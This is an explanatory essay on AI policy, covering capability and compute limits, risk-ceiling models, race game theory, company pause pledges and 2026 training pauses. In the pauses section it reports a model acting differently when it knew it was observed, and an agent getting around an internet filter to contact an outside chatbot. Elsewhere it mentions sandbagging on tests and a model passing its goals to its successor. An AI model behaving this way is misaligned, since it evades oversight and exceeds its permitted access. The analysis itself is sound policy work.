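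### Altman and Brockman's "evolving limits"

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that society limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and relax the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

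They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives $L$ as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common ceiling a week earlier. He thinks new capabilities may appear when $L$ is 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be.

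A law based on this measure would be difficult to write. OpenAI's perplexity values come from its own internal code, so other companies can't reproduce them. Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity OpenAI measured earlier. Pachocki recognizes these problems and wants to combine several measures.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal specifies no initial limit, no one to verify compliance and no penalty. The proposal relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Nobody can estimate the delay until the limit is set. A limit above every planned model would cause no delay, while one at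 today's level would pause further progress until monitoring improved.

### How far do limits on compute slow research?

The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* provides a way to compare limits on compute. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to capability research. Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the speed of research. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten over the whole period.

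The table below uses Gan's equations to calculate how much later the period would end under various limits.

| Limit throughout the period | Delay at the end |
|---|---|
| More compute for safety, taken only from customers | none |
| Research share cut from 50% to 25% | 4 months |
| Research share cut to 10% | 10 months |
| Research share cut to 5% | 15 months |
| Research compute frozen at its starting amount | 14 months |
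| Research compute frozen at a tenth of that amount | 82 months |
| 75-day waiting period | about 3 months |
| 12-month pause at the start, then no limit | 5 months |

Halving the share of compute a company can use for research has a surprisingly small effect. Research slows to about 71% of its previous speed, and total compute grows so fast that the company soon has as much for research as before. A fixed cap is much stricter because it doesn't rise as total compute grows. In this scenario, a limit of 10% of a company's current compute allows 16 times as much after two years as a limit fixed at 10% of what the company had last year.

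The example of 70% for customers and 25% for safety leaves 5% for capability research. That would cause a delay of about 15 months, considerably longer than any waiting period Amodei has proposed. But a fixed share causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. Lifland and colleagues would prefer the delay to come later, when slowing down matters more, and a waiting period is better for that.

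The 12-month pause delays the end by only five months because the company resumes with four times as much compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that this overhang effect occurs only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it. A pause followed by a fixed cap would therefore avoid most of the effect.

The three-month figure for the 75-day waiting period is slightly below the AI Futures Project's range. That range provides little independent support for the figure, since Gan took the 18-month period from the same group.

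Other work suggests that compute matters more or less than Gan assumes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would lengthen a doubling time of four months to eight. The derivation assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, which rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone.

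Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year, but he doubts that compute caps alone would slow innovation dramatically. His evidence comes from models that people developed, so it doesn't establish how well automated researchers would cope with a shortage of compute.

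A cap could also lose its effect if companies learn to use their compute more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that training models to reason often improves them more per unit of compute than other training done after pretraining. Tools such as web search can also make a model more capable without further training. Regulators would therefore have to measure what models can do and tighten the cap if they improved too quickly. Lifland and colleagues recommend such measurements, although companies might try to make their models underperform on the tests.

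### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan's main question is whether a regulator can promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. Answering it requires separating two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in operation. Step hazard is the danger of each step to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. If $F$ is capability, $\dot F$ the speed at which it rises and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge, the total danger per month is

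$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where $h$ is the state hazard and $k$ the hazard per unit of progress, both before any safety measures. Going at half speed doubles the months a company spends at each level of capability, which increases the total state hazard. The total step hazard stays the same, because the company still takes every step. So a slowdown that produces no safety knowledge makes catastrophe more likely in this model unless later progress speeds up enough to compensate.

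The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% for each. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings, since $2^{5.8}$ is roughly 57. If a company devoted all its compute to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months.

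The company has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the company can lose another 12 without a rival overtaking it. The 17-month figure, which seems to leave plenty of time, applies only if no compute goes to development, and it depends on how productive safety research is.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's scenario | Time per halving | Time for 5.8 halvings |
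|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| Same | 2.9 months | 17 months |
| 69% | 4.3 months | 25 months |
| 57% | 5.2 months | 30 months |
| Half | 5.9 months | 34 months |
| A quarter | 11.8 months | 69 months |

Below 57%, no policy can keep both promises. At 69% or above, Gan finds a policy that can. The company first uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the other seven eighths for further safety research. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't determine whether any policy would work.

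The chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Under the learn-first policy, it falls to 2% if safety research is as productive as in the scenario, and to 8% if research is only 69% as productive.

Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months under this plan. Over five years they would lose only 13% of the value of AI services, because later services are worth much more than early ones. A regulator who could rule out productivity lower than in the scenario could choose a milder version, which starts with 7.5 months of learning and gives customers some compute during development. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value over five years (about half over two years), and a risk of 8% would remain.

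A company without customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for its computers, yet Gan assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months. The plan would slow AI development only a little if this growth continues. A government or patient investors would have to cover the lost revenue, or the company would have to serve customers and accept a slower start on safety.

### Judgments, not measurements

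Gan emphasizes that the scenario's numbers are examples rather than estimates. The AI Futures Project offered them "for the sake of example", including the 75% risk at full speed, the 18-month period and the year of permissible delay. The project also guessed that a good system of risk assessments could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction. The figure of 2.9 months per halving is therefore based on a guess about how well a policy would work, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from a future model.

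Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe, including one group of forecasters' 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Lower probabilities reduce Gan's ceiling in the same proportion, so the company still needs the same number of halvings. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the final model were a fifth as dangerous, the company would need only 3.5 halvings, which would take about ten months.

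The plan also depends on safety methods developed on early models working on later ones. If half of this knowledge becomes useless as capabilities rise, the policy that worked at 69% fails even at the productivity the scenario assumes. Chen and colleagues' tests of repairs on larger models are mildly encouraging, but the models in Gan's scenario advance much further.

The same assumption affects the best time for a pause. A 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the start of the period, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Gan also tried a case in which stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge is lost. The best start then moves to the tenth month, but the final risk is only slightly lower than with an immediate start, at 27% instead of 30%. Unless waiting helps more than this, a company unsure when to pause loses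 little by starting early.

A monthly ceiling may also be less strict than it sounds. If companies stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The total is much lower in the simulations because the monthly risk stays below the ceiling for most of the period. A cap on total risk over the whole period would prevent companies from using their full allowance every month.

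Even a 1% risk per month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour. They suggest this limit only because they doubt that the United States could get the risk much lower on its own without losing its lead over China.

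### What each rule leaves uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways of limiting something like pollution. When the regulator doesn't know how expensive it will be for companies to cut back, a tax fixes the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman showed that a limit is better when damage rises steeply with each extra unit of pollution, and a tax is better when the cost of cutting back rises steeply.

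In Gan's model, a risk ceiling fixes the level of danger, but the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The ceiling delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum compute shares, at the setting Gan tests, cause a delay of about a year however productive safety research is, but they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if that research achieves nothing. A 21-month limit on the models used for research, which also causes a one-year delay, would raise it by 17 points because the company would spend more time with its most dangerous models.

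A capability limit, such as the one Altman and Brockman propose, restricts what companies may build, but it doesn't determine how long they will have to wait at the limit or how dangerous a model just below it will be.

Weitzman's reasoning supports a ceiling on danger if a slightly more capable model could be much more dangerous. It also supports a firm limit on delay if losing the lead to a less careful rival would be equally disastrous. A regulator can guarantee both limits only if it can rule out the possibility that safety research will be unproductive, so better evidence on how much that research achieves would be very valuable. Without that evidence, the regulator has to choose which limit to give up if the research achieves too little.

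Regulators would make smaller mistakes with a rule they can adjust. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends caps that rise at a variable rate, or taxes that regulators can change, because nobody can time a complete pause precisely. Both resemble the adaptive speed limits described earlier. Regulators would still have to notice that a rule is failing before the damage is done.

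### Can anyone write a convincing safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a given model or activity will not cause serious harm. Using it as a legal test would put the burden of proof on the developer.

Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument for a dangerous model. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgment, while companies and governments pressed them to let development continue. Westover expects the auditors to give in, leaving companies to carry on as before with official approval. Without a clear standard, auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

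Westover also thinks a test at deployment would miss some of the danger. Thieves could steal a company's methods, or a model it had decided not to deploy. And if running a model on difficult tests might count against the company, it would have a reason to run fewer of them, and the public would know less about what the model could do.

Supporters have a partial answer to the problem of timing. Altman says OpenAI now writes safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Reviewing a plan before training could catch some dangers that a review before release would miss, though it wouldn't by itself protect the model from theft. OpenAI also writes these cases itself, so they don't show that an outside auditor could tell a good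 one from a bad one.

The better argument for safety cases is that they reward companies for reducing danger. A company gains nothing under a compute cap by choosing a safer but less efficient design, whereas that choice could allow it to continue under a risk ceiling or safety case. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a company that catches its model trying to pass on its goals to the next model. The company should withdraw the model and fix the problem, but a rule that only limits research compute wouldn't require it to. They consider a well-run system of risk assessments the best option, but accept that it would take time to build and that companies would try to influence the assessors.

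Lifland also supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, even though the science of risk assessment is immature. He expects disputes over its judgments and many other problems, but thinks the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. That is a good reason to give the government this power, although it doesn't show that officials would use it well.

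The test's strictness would depend on what auditors do when the evidence is inconclusive. If they must refuse permission, and Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing case, the requirement would work as a pause on dangerous models. If they may approve a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, the requirement might not slow development at all. For that reason, Westover would restrict research now, through a six-month waiting period or a cap on compute, and use the time to develop better ways to assess risk. Lifland and colleagues, who are more optimistic about safety cases, would introduce their options in nearly the same order.

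## What can one company or country do while rivals keep going?

Most of these limits need a government that can bind every developer. Until one does, a company that slows down bears the disadvantage alone, and how much it improves safety depends on what its rivals do next. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents one of several models of AI races, quotes this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

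### How rivalry lowers caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

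Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the one case in $n$ where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when $se/\mu = 1/n$, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster} = 1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

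There is no risk at all if $\mu \ge en$. The table uses this formula, and the ones for better-informed teams, with $\mu = 1$. At that value, a fully careful team with the greatest possible skill only ties with an unskilled team that takes no precautions.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
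| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always helps, and more teams usually make things worse. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner is highly skilled and doesn't need to cut corners. Information about the teams' skill raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

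The percentages depend on the assumption that a team can trade safety for speed one for one. The teams also choose once and can't react to each other, which greatly affects the result about information.

### When does a safety rule help?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a rule would improve on what competitors do by themselves. In their model, a team that skips safety work moves $s$ times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability $p$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Careful teams never have a disaster.

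If the prize is large and close, it determines almost all of a team's earnings. Suppose that $s$ is 1.5 and that two careful teams earn 50 each per round. Two careless teams finish in two thirds of the time, so they average $75(1-p)$ each. If a careless team races a careful one, the careless team takes the whole prize and averages $150(1-p)$, and the careful team gets nothing.

| Probability of disaster | Each team, both careful | Each team, both careless | Careless team against a careful one |
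|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

Two teams do better if both are careful when $50 > 75(1-p)$. In general, this is true when $p > 1 - 1/s$, which in the example means $p$ must be above about 33%.

To predict whether teams will be careful, Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whatever earns more. Against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless, caution earns 25 on average and carelessness earns $112.5(1-p)$. Caution therefore spreads only when $p > 1 - 1/(3s)$, which is 78% here.

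When the risk of ruin from carelessness is above 78%, so many careless teams are ruined that the rest are careful anyway, and a rule adds nothing. Below 33%, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones, so enforcing caution makes both poorer. Between 33% and 78%, a rule helps because competition makes teams careless even though they would all earn more if everyone were careful.

In the part of this band above 67%, a rule might need little enforcement. A team facing a careful rival earns more by being careful too, as the 70% row shows, so a believable assurance that the rival will be careful could be enough. Between 33% and 67%, each team gains by cheating, whatever the other does.

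The claim that rules are harmful at low risk is the weakest part of the model, because it counts only the racers' earnings as welfare. Suppose a disaster also harms everyone else by ten times the value of the prize. Two careless teams then produce $150(1-p) - 1000p$ in total, compared with 100 from two careful ones, so caution is better for society once $p$ passes about 4%. The teams' own incentives haven't changed, so a rule now helps when $p$ is between about 4% and 78%. If the disaster is human extinction, the lower limit falls almost to zero.

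The upper limit can change too, rising to 94% with five teams, since one careless team is enough to win the race. Letting the disaster also hit careful rivals makes no difference when the prize is close, because in this model a team that has already lost the race has nothing left to lose. If the prize is far away, speed matters much less than the chance of getting caught, and in some cases more risk-taking would raise the racers' earnings. A regulator would need to know the risk, the speed gained and the distance to the prize to use these results directly, and nobody knows any of these for frontier AI.

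Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game, in which unsafe choices moved them 1.5 steps instead of one. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but found no difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. The researchers hadn't planned these last comparisons, so they need repeating, and a short game between strangers is only a rough guide to how companies behave.

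### Can rivals restrain each other?

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate $g$, where 1 is the top speed of development. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. Firms that start level with safety both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if

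$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for them as the risks of racing. For example, if racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety improves half as fast as they can develop, pacing is better once the risk from racing exceeds about 10% a year.

When the risk of disaster is low, firms always race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can persist, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. This holds even if the firms don't care about anyone else, but the disaster must threaten their own profits. A harm that falls mostly on outsiders would give them little reason to pace.

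The risk in this model comes only from the most capable firm. If the leader stops, the danger stops growing until its rival catches up. But when two firms are equally capable, one of them stopping achieves nothing if the other continues. So there is more reason to ask for restraint from a firm that is ahead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's progress only when they deploy a model, one can build a larger lead before its rivals respond, so it gains more by cheating on any agreement to hold back. This is a realistic worry because AI companies now use unreleased models internally for months.

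*Racing to Ruin* deals with firms that stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, it can stop first and count on a rational rival to follow. If firms find out slowly, both may carry on until disaster. They may also do so if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who would never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can backfire at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until its rival has stopped.

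This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can reward restraint and respond to cheating, which fits companies that compete for years. In *Import AI 468* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark draws a parallel with nuclear arms control and says he wants tools to verify what companies report about their own AI development.

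### How much does acting alone achieve?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them.

A firm can rationally join a race that it expects to leave it worse off. Suppose two equally matched firms compete for a prize worth 100, and the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm 80. If both race, each can expect 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 80 = −28. A firm that stays out while the other races can expect −48, because a disaster would still hit it. Each firm therefore takes part, although both would be better off if neither did. This could explain why company leaders warn about AI and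 ask for regulation while they continue to build it.

The model gives some support to acting alone. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, rivals should slow down in response if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. A policy that the firm can rewrite whenever it likes may not be credible enough to have this effect. Limits on compute are also less reliable than they look, because in a market with few firms they can reduce spending on safety as well as speed.

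Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares individual and joint restraint in the takeoff scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If all the labs followed a rule that served their joint interests, the race would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab adopted the rule, its rivals would slow down only partway, and the industry would get only part of the benefit.

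The common rule is so strict that, by Gan's equations, it would leave each lab about 0.06% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% in the race. Development would finish in 69 months only because total compute would have grown nearly 3,000-fold by then. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but faced no speed limit, the risk would fall only to 54%.

Gan attributes most of the excess speed to the contest for commercial leadership, and a smaller part to each lab ignoring the danger it creates for others. But Gan set the strength of that contest so that labs in the model would spend half their compute on research. The strength of the race is therefore an assumption, not a measurement of how strongly real companies respond to each other. A company would lose less by holding back if its rivals cared less about finishing first.

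If labs published every discovery immediately, there would be no contest in Gan's model, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

### Competitor clauses and pause pledges

Companies have written the same reasoning into their policies. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

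There is a reasonable case for a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when anyone can already get the same dangerous capability from a rival. Tight safeguards at the second company would then prevent little additional harm. But the second company's model may be cheaper or more capable, and that company judges for itself whether relaxing its safeguards adds any danger. If several companies adopt such a clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them.

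In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Limiting Anthropic's promise to times when it has a significant lead makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader can reduce the danger by stopping. But the promise then doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take the greatest risks. Anthropic would presumably decide for itself how large a lead is significant. 80,000 Hours objects more generally that companies set their own limits, evaluate their own models and can change the limits at any time.

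### The pauses of 2026

Both companies later held back work anyway.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | Reason | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for the training, 28 August for the large run |
| September | OpenAI | Training and other tool use by its most capable models | A model got unauthorized internet access | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
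| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Precaution, with no incident | At least January |

OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the pause of a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, but 80,000 Hours reports that the testers said they still couldn't judge whether Astra was safe. The model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released it anyway. Evidently, either the pause was too short to establish whether Astra was safe or OpenAI wasn't prepared to wait until the testers could tell.

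The September incident began when an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and the other work. By early December it had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption didn't delay it for long.

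What a company does when it resumes also matters. Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack that the company kept training the same model afterwards instead of going back to a version from before the agents learned to break in. Clark, who stresses he has no inside knowledge, urged OpenAI to explain what it had done. If Mowshowitz is right, tighter security did not remove the behaviour the agents had learned.

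Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down loses them ground to competitors, but gives no figures. As a rough guide, if the leading company is three months ahead, stopping all progress for two weeks would use up about 15% of its lead. These pauses lose less ground than that because other research continued, which is why Anthropic's six-week delay barely changes the AI Futures Project's forecast. Pauses will lose more ground as AI takes over more of the research, since a rival could then make several months' worth of progress, at today's speed, during a one-month pause.

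Some observers doubt the companies' motives. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations: established companies may want to shut out newcomers, control their spending before selling shares, or cover for a shortage of compute. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The timing is awkward, but it doesn't reveal the motive, because a common slowdown could both protect Anthropic's position and reduce the risk.

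There is little sign that any of these pauses changed what a rival did. Siegler wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding models back without a formal agreement, but OpenAI had its own problems. Frontier work also continued, with three unreleased models finishing training between July and October. For commercial reasons, other companies showed less interest in leading. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon, both large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, said they could accept others being ahead.

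Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for a response to a rival's pause, because it followed OpenAI's and no incident had forced it. But Anthropic didn't make the delay conditional on anything OpenAI did. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits later the same day, which is different from postponing a training run. The evidence would be clearer if a company stopped something, gave a rival's pause as its reason, and resumed if the rival did.

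### Would an American slowdown let China catch up?

The usual argument against the United States slowing down is that China would catch up. Westover estimates that the American lead is several months, which suggests that China could do so quickly. How quickly depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work, whether by copying published methods, training on the answers of American models or stealing secrets.

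Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by six months of progress at full American speed. Chinese developers could go just as fast, but a share $c$ of their progress comes from copying and slows in proportion when American progress slows. If American developers work at a fraction $v$ of full speed, their lead shrinks by $(1-c)(1-v)$ months of progress each calendar month.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | How long the lead lasts in a full American pause | How long it lasts at half speed |
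|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

Pausing completely and slowing to half speed would delay American progress by the same total amount before the lead runs out. If the lead is six months, either approach would yield Amodei's extra one or two years only if copying accounts for between half and three quarters of Chinese progress. Nobody has established the real share.

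The simple formula probably overstates how much copying helps a country that slows down. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American work for a while after new work stopped, with less left to copy as they caught up. Theft could also end the lead at once, no matter how fast American developers were moving. A country that plans to use its lead to work on safety therefore has an especially strong reason to protect its models and methods first.

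Export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow the rival directly. If they held Chinese developers to three quarters of full American speed, a six-month American lead would last eight months in a full American pause, even if the Chinese developers copied nothing. The effect on capability is hard to predict because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. 80,000 Hours points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in early 2025 that rivaled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the compute.

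One of the IFP proposals Clark lists is extending the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. A longer lead helps with that only if the government and companies are willing to let it shrink while they work on those risks.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why even a disaster that would hit both sides may not deter them. If a rival will launch anyway, with the same chance of destroying everyone, a country can't reduce that risk by holding back, so its decision depends only on who wins if things go well.

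The argument fails if one side's restraint reduces the risk. Suppose racing gives a country an even chance of winning with a 30% risk of catastrophe, while holding back means certain defeat but lowers the risk to 20%. If the country values its own success at 1, the rival's success at $w$ and catastrophe at 0, racing is worth $0.35 + 0.35w$ and holding back is worth $0.8w$. Holding back is better if $w$ is above 0.78. If racing carries a 50% risk and holding back carries a 10% risk, holding back is better if $w$ is above 0.38.

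Two officials who agree about the risk can still disagree about racing because one fears a rival country's victory far more than the other does. This fear is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and diplomacy can affect it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds. It argues that racing gives up some safety for speed, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an arms race in which humanity loses control of AI altogether. Neither argument helps much if the rival would race at full speed regardless. In that case, restraint gains no more time than the company or country's lead over the rival.

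It is also unclear what "winning" the race would mean. Lawfare argues that making an AI lead permanent would require destroying a rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring the rival continually, or threatening it with annihilation. Few people who talk about winning the race have openly argued for either. Without such measures, the rival eventually develops dangerous capabilities too, and the leader needs an agreement or a defence by then.

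### Washington and Beijing

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have accepted a limit on the speed of development. Both dismissed Amodei's proposal, and the incident hotline they have moved towards wouldn't limit speed.

In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow development, because each lab still gains as much from going faster as it did before, though the audits could reduce the risk in other ways.

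More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. A new American law could bind every company in the country at once, which would end the race among them but leave competition with China.

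## How strict should safeguards and release limits be?

Even if a company keeps training because its rivals do, it still decides what happens to each finished model. It can block certain requests, restrict who gets access, or keep the model to itself.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Many AI services run a filter (or "classifier") alongside the main model. The filter is usually another AI model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. It can block a harmless request (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a missed danger).

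Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only one in 527 blocked requests is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare.

That may still be a good trade. A filter scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which the filter blocks a request. The table compares the setting above with a looser and a stricter one, using made-up but plausible error rates.

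| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Extra false alarms per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 80 | 5,000 | 63 |
| Middle (95%, 0.5%) | 95 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Strict (99%, 5%) | 99 | 500,000 | 112,500 |

If a false alarm costs a user a dollar's worth of time, the strict setting is best only when a missed request does more than $112,500 of damage on average. A request for help with a small fraud doesn't come close. A request for help with a biological weapon might, even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a trillion-dollar disaster, since the average damage would then be $1 million. In general, if a missed danger costs $H$ and a false alarm costs $c$, the filter should block a request when its probability of being harmful is above

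$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+H}$$

So one product may need a strict filter for biology and a loose one for fraud.

$H$ should include only the damage that blocking would prevent. In a post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find those they can. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that helped an attacker find it just before then would have been dangerous, but every scanner detects it today.

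A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests may stop a smaller share of attackers, because they can try again. With 14 independent attempts, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one request through. But one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

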